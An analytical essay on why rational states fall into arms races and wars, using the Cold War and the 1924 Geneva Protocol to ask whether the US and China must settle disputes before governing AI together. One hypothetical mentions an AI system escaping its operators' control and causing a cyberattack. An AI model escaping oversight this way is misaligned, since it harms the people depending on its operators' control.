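# Rational conflict between great powers, and whether they need an agreed way to settle disputes before they govern AI together

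## How rational states end up in arms races and wars

States that understand their interests and pursue them sensibly can still end up in arms races and wars that leave all of them worse off. The reasons such states fail to agree affect whether rival great powers, above all the United States and China, need an agreed way to settle disputes before they can govern advanced AI together or hand joint decisions to a powerful AI. Political scientists have a fairly precise account of those reasons.

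War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid those losses. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) put the puzzle of why they fight anyway at the center of the subject. Leaders may expect to gain more from a war than they lose, but that does not explain why they fight, because a deal could have brought them more still. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attack, explains why states are free to fight but not why they do so when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Fearon leaves out leaders who misjudge through bias, and leaders who profit from wars while their citizens bear the losses. He thinks both matter a good deal in practice, but wants to know what would cause war without them.

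### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, want the same stake and can divide it in any proportion. Let p be the probability that A would win a war in which the winner takes everything, and let cA and cB be what the war would cost each side, measured in shares of the stake. A then expects p − cA from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − cA. B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below p + cB. Both sides therefore do better than war under every split that gives A a share between

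p − cA and p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, which is exactly what the two states would burn by fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 100, A has a 0.6 probability of winning a war, and war would cost each side 10. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70, and a 60–40 split leaves each 10 better off than war would. These costs are measured relative to how much a state values the stake, so when a state cares intensely about the issue, the same casualties count as a smaller cost and the range of splits that both sides prefer to war is narrower.

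The result needs only three assumptions. First, there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, leaders do not prefer a fifty-fifty gamble for the whole stake to a sure half of it. Third, the stake can be divided. Fearon finds none of these very demanding, though he allows that Hitler may have preferred such gambles. So a peaceful bargain should almost always exist, and an explanation of war has to show why rational leaders cannot find it or rely on it.

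### Private information

Leaders can fail to agree on a split within the range because they do not know where it lies. In the example, suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B has a weapon A does not know about and puts its own chance at 0.7. A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 60, which adds up to more than the 100 available.

Rational states can risk war even when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, but A does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. A can demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 90, which B will accept only if its cost is 30. Demanding 90 brings A 90 if B accepts and 50 if B fights, so it is the better choice whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to accept. A can therefore rationally run a risk of war of nearly one in two. Fearon proves more generally that a state does best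 with a demand that carries some chance of war if it is unsure of its rival's costs and its own are not too high.

A state cannot learn how tough its rival is by asking, because the rival gains from sounding tough whether it is or not. This is the private information problem, in which each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it gains by hiding or exaggerating. A state's claims are credible only when backed by steps that a bluffer would refuse to take, such as mobilizing troops, signing an alliance or staking a leader's standing at home. Unfortunately, these steps often convince a rival by making war more likely.

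Fearon illustrates the problem with July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly he backed Austria and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference to mediate the dispute. As a result, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stern warning until July 29, when backing down had become much harder.

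Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 because they disagreed about their relative strength, rather than about each other's resolve. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain. Japan's chief of staff, who had better intelligence, gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not usefully share what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe a rival's praise of its own army, and revealing the plan of attack would have let Russia prepare for it.

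This mechanism seems to explain how wars begin better than why they continue. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength quite well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. He also thinks the mechanism gives the wrong explanation for 1939, because Britain fought as it became sure that it would not meet Hitler's demands, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him. Even Fearon concedes that he knows of no clear case in which an opponent's stubbornness in a crisis led leaders to conclude that they were more likely to lose than they had thought.

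### Commitment problems

Two states may know everything relevant about each other and still fight. In a commitment problem, a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can trust the other to keep it. The threat of later retaliation, which can deter ordinary cheating, doesn't help here because the victim would be dead.

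A large advantage in striking first can also lead rational states to war. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will then stay at peace only if it gets at least 65, and B only if it gets at least 45, which adds up to more than the 100 available. In general, no peaceful split is safe when the gain from attacking first (here 30) exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war (here 20). Fearon doubts that this often happens. Europe's leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He suggests that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, so that an otherwise harmless misjudgment leaves no room for a deal.

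A shift in power is the more common danger. Suppose the stake is worth 100 today and 900 later. B's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now but will be 0.2 later, once A has grown stronger. A war at either time reduces each side's payoff by 50 and settles everything from then on.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 1,000 − 50 = 550. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 today. Later, A could expect 0.8 × 900 − 50 = 670 from going to war, so nobody will believe a promise by A to accept less. That leaves B at most 230 of the later 900, or 330 in all.

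| Outcome | B expects | A expects |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 550 | 350 |
| Peace with no guarantee | at most 330 | at least 670 |
| A binding split of 600–400 | 600 | 400 |

So B attacks, although a binding split of 600 for B and 400 for A would leave both better off than the war does. A would gladly sign such a contract today, but B would be foolish to trust it, because A would have to hand over 500 of the later 900 when it could fight for far more. B fears the peace it will have to accept when it is weak, and Fearon stresses that it need not fear a later attack.

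In Powell's general version, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after each side has received what it could expect from fighting. In the example, A's prospects from war rise from 350 to 670, a shift of 320, while the surplus is only 1,000 − 550 − 350 = 100. Whether war follows depends on how fast power shifts. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, waiting could be worth up to 555 to B, and peace would become possible again.

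Powell finds the same condition in first strikes, since a state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives its rival the advantage of surprise. He also finds it in disputes over something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the gain to press for more. In a model of Fearon's that Powell reworks, a state can keep taking slices of territory without a war as long as each slice changes the odds of winning one only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds sharply.

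It is less clear how often real shifts in power are large enough to meet this condition. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, acknowledges that it seems to require a very large shift, and that a declining state can offset part of its decline by spending more on arms. Fearon notes that a rising state may also have good reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it, as eighteenth- and nineteenth-century powers sometimes did by letting their neighbors make matching gains. If a state expected AI to give its rival a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state overpower all the others, it would face the example's problem in an extreme form, with little time to rearm and little reason to believe a promise of restraint.

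The expense of staying armed can also lead states to fight, and Powell adds it to the model. If two very patient states together spend a tenth of their resources every year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy less than a tenth, at least one of them would rather fight than keep paying for deterrence. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States did neither, but the same risk applies to proposals to rely on deterrence because it requires no agreement.

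### Stakes that are hard to divide

Some disputes are over things that cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. If none of the few possible outcomes falls within the bargaining range, war could be rational for that reason alone. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts its importance, because states have other ways to reach a deal. They can pay each other, as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When leaders treat an issue as indivisible, the reason is usually domestic politics.

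Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the earlier example, the stake is worth 100, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 10. Suppose the stake is an island that only one state can own. A lottery that gives A the island with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 and 30, so both should prefer the lottery. But the loser of the lottery still has an army and may decide to fight anyway. Powell compares this to a business dispute in which both firms would rather accept binding arbitration than pay for a lawsuit, an arrangement that is worth having only if the loser has to obey the ruling.

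I

### The security dilemma and two kinds of arms race

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, so they arm in turn. This is the security dilemma, and it can drive arms races. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis remarks that they were right, but that they overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

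Fearon objects that none of this explains war, because one state's fear of another's arms does not explain why the two cannot strike a bargain. The objection seems right, but an arms race is costly even if it never ends in war, and it can cause the rapid shifts in power that make war rational.

How hard it is to stop a race depends on what each side wants most. In the tables below, 4 is the best outcome for a state and 1 the worst, and A's number comes first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma each state would most like to be the only one armed:

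| Prisoner's Dilemma | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by arming, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B disarms, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both disarmed.

In a stag hunt, which takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit, each state would most like both to disarm:

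| Stag hunt | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now disarms if it is sure enough that B will. If we treat the numbers as amounts and not just rankings, A needs to be 50 percent sure. If disarming alone would mean ruin, with a payoff of −7 instead of 1, A needs to be 90 percent sure. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state can wait and see if it could survive a rival's cheating, but otherwise it will arm on slight suspicion.

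In a stag hunt, diplomacy may need to provide only reassurance and verification (ways for each party to check that the other is keeping an agreement). Fearon thinks two states would seldom fail to coordinate if that were their only difficulty. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance makes cheating more tempting. The parties need to deal with each other repeatedly, so that a state that cheats loses later what it gains now, and this works only if the victim survives to retaliate. Leaders may not know which game they are in, because a state that wants to be the only one armed has a strong incentive to pretend it would rather disarm.

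States can also end up in the worse game by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favored building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

In Fearon's (2018) model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. The arms race in this model does not depend on doubt about the other side's aims. Arming to deter uses resources, which makes the status quo less valuable to the state that arms. A state that values peace less is harder to deter, so its rival must arm more. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends the model and finds that a greater offensive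 advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, contrary to the common view that weapons favoring the attacker always make matters worse. Knowing whether a new technology favors attack or defense is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous it will be.

### Forms of dispute resolution and levels of AI coordination

Dispute resolution is any agreed procedure for settling a disagreement. Its forms differ mainly in who decides and whether the parties have promised to obey the decision.

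| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties work out terms themselves. | The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. |
| Mediation | An outsider carries information and proposes terms, which the parties remain free to refuse. | Grey proposed a conference of powers in July 1914. |
| Arbitration | A panel chosen for the case gives a ruling that the parties have agreed to obey. | In 1872 a panel in Geneva ordered Britain to compensate the United States for the damage done by the *Alabama*, a British-built Confederate warship. |
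| Adjudication | A standing court gives a ruling that the parties have agreed to obey. | In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon over Nigeria's claim. |
| Consultative commission | A standing body of the treaty parties discusses suspected breaches but cannot impose a ruling. | The United States and the Soviet Union set one up under their 1972 treaty on missile defenses. |

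"Governing AI together" can likewise mean very different things, and how much agreement it requires depends on which of them one has in mind. It helps to separate four levels:

1. **Contact and incident channels.** The states can reach each other quickly when something goes wrong. An example would be a hotline on which Washington could tell Beijing that an AI system had escaped its operators' control and that the resulting cyberattack was not deliberate.
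2. **Verified limits.** The states accept fixed restrictions and check each other's compliance. They might cap the computing power that goes into training a single model and let inspectors into large data centers.
3. **A shared body that takes new decisions.** A joint board might vote, case by case, on whether a laboratory may train a more powerful system than any before it.
4. **An AI with the final say.** The states might let a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, divide the resources of space between them, with no appeal.

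At the first two levels, a government knows what it is agreeing to when it signs. At the third and fourth, it promises to obey future decisions, including some that may go against it, and must keep that promise even if it later becomes strong enough to break it.

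## The Cold War arms race as a test case

The Cold War is the best-documented case of two great powers that distrusted each other, had no authority above them and had overwhelming reasons to avoid a war. They avoided war but built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. If each side was sensibly pursuing its interests, only a change in incentives, such as an agreement that both could verify, could have stopped the race. Better information or different leaders might have been enough if the race came from mistakes or domestic politics.

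### Stockpiles and costs

The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. The estimates below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the disarmament coalition CNDP India's copy of a table by researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
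| 1970 | 26,662 | 11,643 |
| 1980 | 24,304 | 30,062 |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 |
| 1990 | 21,004 | 37,000 |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 21,000 |

The Soviet figures are much less certain than the American ones, because the Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces. The 1986 peak also seems to include retired weapons. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) lists 4,277 Soviet warheads awaiting dismantlement that year, and without them the Soviet total would be about 40,700. Kristensen and Norris estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that the world has built more than 125,000 warheads, 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. About 12,187 remained at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

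The two arsenals grew at different times. The American arsenal went from about 1,400 warheads to more than 24,000 during Eisenhower's presidency, when the Soviet Union never had more than about 2,500. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). By 1980 it had fallen by almost a quarter, while the Soviet total had more than tripled. The fall overstates American restraint, though, because the United States was retiring old battlefield and air-defense weapons while putting several warheads on each new long-range missile.

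In *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, Schwartz (1998) estimates that the United States spent nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, or $98 billion a year, and he considers this a minimum. Only Social Security and the rest of the military cost the federal government more. The explosives were fairly cheap, and 86 percent of the money went to carrying, targeting and controlling them and to defending against enemy nuclear weapons. Soviet costs are harder to establish, but CIA estimates from the 1980s put total Soviet military spending at around 15 percent of national output, more than twice the American share.

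### Private information and the missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, spent the next few years boasting about how many of these missiles he had. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had turned out 250 in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say this when the country had only two or three. His father replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it, because that would prevent an attack.

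The son was about right. Norris and Cochran (1997) estimate in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* that the Soviet Union had two warheads on intercontinental missiles at the end of 1960 and about ten a year later.

On Fearon's account, a state should discount claims that its rival would make whether or not they were true. But American officials had some reason to take Soviet claims about missiles seriously. Sputnik had proved that the rocket worked, Soviet secrecy kept them from counting the missiles, and an underestimate looked far more dangerous than an overestimate. The Air Force gave the highest estimates, but even the CIA's were well above the actual number. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he could not say so convincingly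 without revealing the flights. Japan had faced the same difficulty in 1904, when it could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its war plans.

American satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind in intercontinental missiles, yet the American build-up continued. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, published by the American environmental group NRDC, lists 13 American warheads on intercontinental missiles at the end of 1960 and 952 at the end of 1964, when the Soviet Union had about 200. The Air Force reached its planned 1,000 Minuteman missiles in April 1967.

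Private information therefore explains the alarm of the late 1950s better than it explains the size of the force that followed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, partly defended the buildup in 1967, saying that the United States would have built fewer weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans, but that it had to prepare for what the Soviet Union might build. Satellites could count the missiles already in place but could not show how many more the Soviet Union planned to build.

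The bluff also hurt Khrushchev badly. It gave the Americans a reason to build the large missile force that he lacked, and in October 1961 they publicly announced that they were far ahead.

### Shifting power and the debate on preventive war

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union turned it down, so from 1949 the United States faced something close to Powell's problem of shifting power. At the end of that year, the United States had 235 warheads and the Soviet Union had one. Five years later, they had 2,063 and 150. But the American lead would lose much of its value once Soviet bombers could destroy American cities.

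Some Americans favored preventive war, as the model suggests they would. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the Navy, suggested in an August 1950 speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. The following month the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter how quickly he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, also favored attacking early. Eisenhower took the argument seriously. In the 1953 letter in which he worried about the cost of endless deterrence, he also asked whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best possible moment. By early 1955 he had rejected preventive war in his formal security policy.

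Part of the reason was that the war would have been very destructive. NSC 68, a secret American policy paper of April 1950, judged that atomic attacks alone would not make Moscow surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

Peace was also less bad for the declining side than it is in Powell's model, where a state attacks because a stronger rival will later take most of what it has. The United States was going to lose its ability to attack with impunity, but it could still destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, so Moscow would not be able to dictate terms. Power shifted enormously, but peace still looked no worse than war to the United States. A decisive advantage in AI might be different in both respects if it let one state disarm the other permanently and with little damage to itself.

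### Did each side really prefer to arm?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side arms because it would most like to be the only one armed. The psychologist Scott Plous doubted that this was true of the superpowers. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he used survey answers from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and also reviewed both countries' public declarations. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them accurately.

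Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, calls this a "Perceptual Dilemma", in which both sides most prefer mutual arms reductions and least prefer disarming while the other arms, but each believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. His evidence includes a second survey, in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders preferred.

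These conditions produce an arms race between two states that would both rather disarm. The table shows the game as state A sees it, scored like the earlier two. A has the preferences of a stag hunt player but believes B has those of a Prisoner's Dilemma player.

| What A believes | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A expects B to arm whatever happens, so A arms too, to get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. B reasons the same way about A. Both end up with 2 when both could have had 4, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right to arm.

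If Plous is correct, the superpowers were in a stag hunt without knowing it, and reassurance could have achieved much more than it could in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends that one side go first with a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps. In an experiment, Plous (1987) compared a strategy that matched the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then matched. The cooperative opening helped more in a Perceptual Dilemma than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

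However, the surveys are weak evidence of what the leaders wanted. A politician who wants superiority has good reason to say he prefers mutual disarmament. The Soviet answers in the first survey came from stand-ins, and the second survey recorded guesses by legislators from countries friendly to Washington. Plous himself accepts that the two countries' preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War. Correcting the misperception would not have ended the danger either, because a state that faces ruin if it disarms alone needs to be very sure that its rival will disarm too.

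One large experiment of this kind took place in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered thousands of battlefield nuclear weapons out of service and took the older Minuteman missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded with similar cuts within days. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 to 13,708 warheads in one year. But the Soviet Union was three months from collapse, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether such a step would have worked in 1962 or 1983.

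### Rival explanations

Some analysts reject the idea that the two states were trapped together in an arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that American programs since the 1960s have been reactions to Soviet arms and aggression and did not drive the race. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) thought the term "arms race" "misleads as much as it informs", although he granted that each country followed the other's programs almost desperately.

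The missile figures give this view some support. The United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, at a little over 1,000. Norris and Cochran estimate that Soviet warheads on such missiles rose from 437 at the end of 1966 to 1,546 at the end of 1970, well past equality. That looks more like seeking superiority than waiting for reassurance. But the Soviet leaders had planned much of this expansion after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they had backed down from a position of weakness. A Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do that to them again. Each side could describe its own build-up as a response, and the order of events does not show which was right.

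Other explanations concern interests within the two governments. Schwartz found that the US Army sought nuclear weapons largely because the Air Force was getting a growing share of the budget, and only later considered how to use them. War games then suggested that fighting with nuclear weapons would cost more than fighting without them, because heavy losses required large reserves. The Air Force and the Navy built rival missile forces partly to keep money from each other. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, likewise pointed to the military, bureaucratic and economic interests behind each weapon.

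Planning errors added to the demand for warheads. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked for forces able to destroy 70 percent of the Soviet industry needed for economic recovery. According to Schwartz, staff officers took this to mean destroying 70 percent of each factory, and for years nobody noticed the mistake, which created a false requirement for perhaps several thousand more warheads.

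The gap between what officials thought sufficient and what the country had is hard to square with a simple calculation of national interest:

| Official | Enough to deter the Soviet Union | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Arleigh Burke, 1957 | 720 warheads on submarines that the enemy could not destroy | Almost six times as many |
| General Maxwell Taylor, 1960 | "A few hundred missiles" | About 7,000 strategic weapons |
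| Robert McNamara, 1964 | An explosive power of 400 megatons | Almost 17,000 megatons |

Source: Schwartz.

A larger arsenal had a strategic purpose if the aim was to destroy the other side's weapons before they could be fired. Neither government fully accepted that it would always be vulnerable, and both kept looking for better missiles, defenses or war plans to end that vulnerability. Each government's search was rational but made the other less secure, which fits the security dilemma better than a theory of pure waste.

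Ideology probably raised the stakes and so narrowed the bargaining range. Many leaders in Moscow believed that capitalism and communism could not coexist permanently, and many in Washington thought the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. But states that shared an ideology could still fight, as Soviet and Chinese troops did on their border in 1969.

Under these explanations, everyone involved may still have been acting sensibly. A general may have good reason to fight for his budget, and a candidate to campaign on a missile gap, even though the country pays for the extra weapons. Strategic rivalry probably explains why there was a race at all, while domestic interests and mistakes probably explain much of its size. If so, many people would still have had reasons to keep building weapons even if a treaty had removed the mutual fear.

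### Danger despite caution

In 1962 Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended airstrikes. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade and negotiated in secret. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private assurance that it would remove its own missiles from Turkey. Both sides preferred this settlement to war, and their leaders reached it within two weeks.

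The leaders did not control everything that happened during the crisis. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

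In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had perhaps 20 minutes before they would strike. He reasoned that a real American attack would be far larger, since five missiles would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet arsenal. He therefore decided not to report an attack. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Two months later Soviet forces readied nuclear weapons during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed a nuclear attack. The American general Leonard Perroots advised against putting American forces on alert in response. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack that autumn.

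Fearon's mechanisms explain why leaders might choose war. But in these incidents no leader wanted war, and the danger came from false information, subordinates with nuclear weapons and the short time available to decide.

Nuclear deterrence may still have kept the peace. The superpowers were rivals for four decades and went through several severe crises, but they never fought each other directly. Brookings' *Atomic Audit* notes that some observers regard the absence of a third world war as proof that the weapons were worth their price. Others think the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to restrain both sides. If Burke and Taylor were right about how many weapons deterrence required, deterrence might explain the peace without justifying 70,000 warheads.

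The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would have had a two in three chance of avoiding one for forty years. With a risk of 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 96 percent, only about 1.4 times as high. Judgments about the risk therefore have to rely more on the near misses, and Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* lists more than a dozen since 1945.

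Much of this risk came from precautions that made sense for each side. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States kept about two-thirds of its operational strategic forces on alert, and that the Soviet Union could fire more than 80 percent of its intercontinental missiles within minutes. A state that took its missiles off alert would have been less likely to start a war by accident, but it would have given its rival more to gain from striking first.

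## The case for settling disputes first

British submarines could destroy dozens of American cities, yet no American government has built weapons to guard against them, because the two countries have no dispute that either would fight over. Those who want rivals to settle their disputes before they limit their weapons argue that states in general arm because they have disputes that may end in force, so a treaty that removes some weapons but leaves the disputes unsettled doesn't remove the reason for arming.

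Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, made this argument in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). People have arms because they think they may have to fight, he wrote, and without them they would fight with their fists or make new weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who ran the League of Nations' disarmament section in the 1920s, drew the same lesson from that job. He thought asking nations to disarm before they agreed on fundamentals was like asking people to go undressed in winter.

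This is only part of the truth, because weapons can also create fear between states that had little to fight over, a problem known as the security dilemma. But the British case suggests that weapons create this fear only where some distrust already exists.

The position also rests on the fact that no treaty foresees every case. Suppose the United States and China cap the computing power that either may use to train a single AI model. Two years later, a Chinese laboratory finds a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computing power. Washington wants to lower the cap, and Beijing answers that it has kept its word. Both are reading the treaty correctly. Unless they have already agreed on who decides, they must bargain again, now with China ahead. Some critics of current plans for AI agreements complain that the plans lack a way to settle such disputes.

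Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues for standing international bodies because governments take too long to negotiate a new response to each technology. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for eight years under a convention on conventional weapons, and in December 2021 they barely agreed to ten more days of talks. But Trager does not call for a general settlement first. He observes that arms control usually does not happen when it would limit the power of powerful states, which is a problem for any plan to make great powers submit to a judge.

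The more a state gives up, the more recourse it needs. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to a state, and there is a 5 percent chance that a joint body will make a bad decision against it. If the state can appeal, or leave and catch up, it might lose 20 from a bad decision. Its expected loss is then 1, so it should join. If it has given up the means to resist, it might lose 500. Its expected loss is then 25, so it should stay out unless it can get the risk below 2 percent. By this reasoning, states don't need a court to set up a hotline, but they need very reliable protection against an AI's mistakes if they give it the final say.

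### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

The League of Nations came close to adopting this approach. Its founding Covenant obliged members to take serious disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, but left them free to fight if the Council could not agree. A draft treaty of 1923 was meant to make disarmament possible by promising military help to any member that was attacked. Many governments, including Britain's, rejected it. The next attempt, the Geneva Protocol of October 1924 (officially the *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*), added compulsory arbitration.

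Legal disputes would go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, although states could make some reservations. For other disputes the procedure ran as follows:

1. The Council tried to mediate, and then to persuade the parties to accept a court or an arbitrator.
2. If they would not, either of them could demand a panel of arbitrators. The Council would choose the members if the parties could not.
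3. If neither made that demand, the Council members who were not involved could impose a solution by a unanimous vote.
4. If they were divided, the Council sent the dispute to arbitrators of its own choosing, whether or not the parties wanted it to.

Except for matters the Court judged internal to a state, every dispute would therefore end in a decision that both sides had promised to obey. The procedure also gave the League a test for aggression. If fighting broke out, the League would presume that a state was the aggressor if it had refused arbitration or defied a ruling, unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise. The other members would then have to apply sanctions against the aggressor.

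The Protocol's drafters made settlement and disarmament depend on each other, though people who want settlement first often use it as a model. The Protocol was to take effect only when a disarmament conference, due in June 1925, had adopted a plan for reducing arms, and it would lapse if states did not carry out the plan. Arthur Henderson, a British Labour politician who helped to write it, told the House of Commons that disarmament was impossible without security and arbitration, and that neither of those was possible without disarmament (Hansard, 1925). Arbitration depended on disarmament because a state with a large army could ignore the arbitrators.

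Delegates from 47 countries recommended the Protocol to their governments, and 17 countries had signed by March 1925. By then a Conservative government had replaced Labour in Britain. Its foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Council on March 12 that Britain would not sign, and that Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa could not accept the Protocol either. According to Papers Past's *Geneva Protocol*, a newspaper report of the speech, he argued that economic sanctions would be much weaker than the drafters supposed, because powerful economies such as the United States were outside the League. He also argued that the emphasis on punishment would turn the League from promoting cooperation to organizing for war. Finally, he said that some states felt unsafe because they doubted that others would keep the Covenant, and he did not see how another promise would reassure them.

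Many British critics feared that a foreign body would command the Royal Navy. Henderson had a good answer, since each government would decide for itself how to use its forces. He was less comfortable when Chamberlain asked whether a country could demand arbitration over any existing border in Europe. Henderson said it could not. The arbitrators could apply the peace treaties of 1919 but not revise them, so a procedure meant to settle all disputes excluded the one most likely to cause a war, Germany's wish to change its borders.

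Britain preferred special arrangements for particular dangers. Later in 1925 it guaranteed Germany's western borders in the Locarno treaties, but not its borders with Poland and Czechoslovakia. An Irish memorandum in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy reports that the British refusal of the Protocol had felt like a death sentence to delegates from central Europe. The disarmament conference finally opened in 1932, and Germany walked out the following year.

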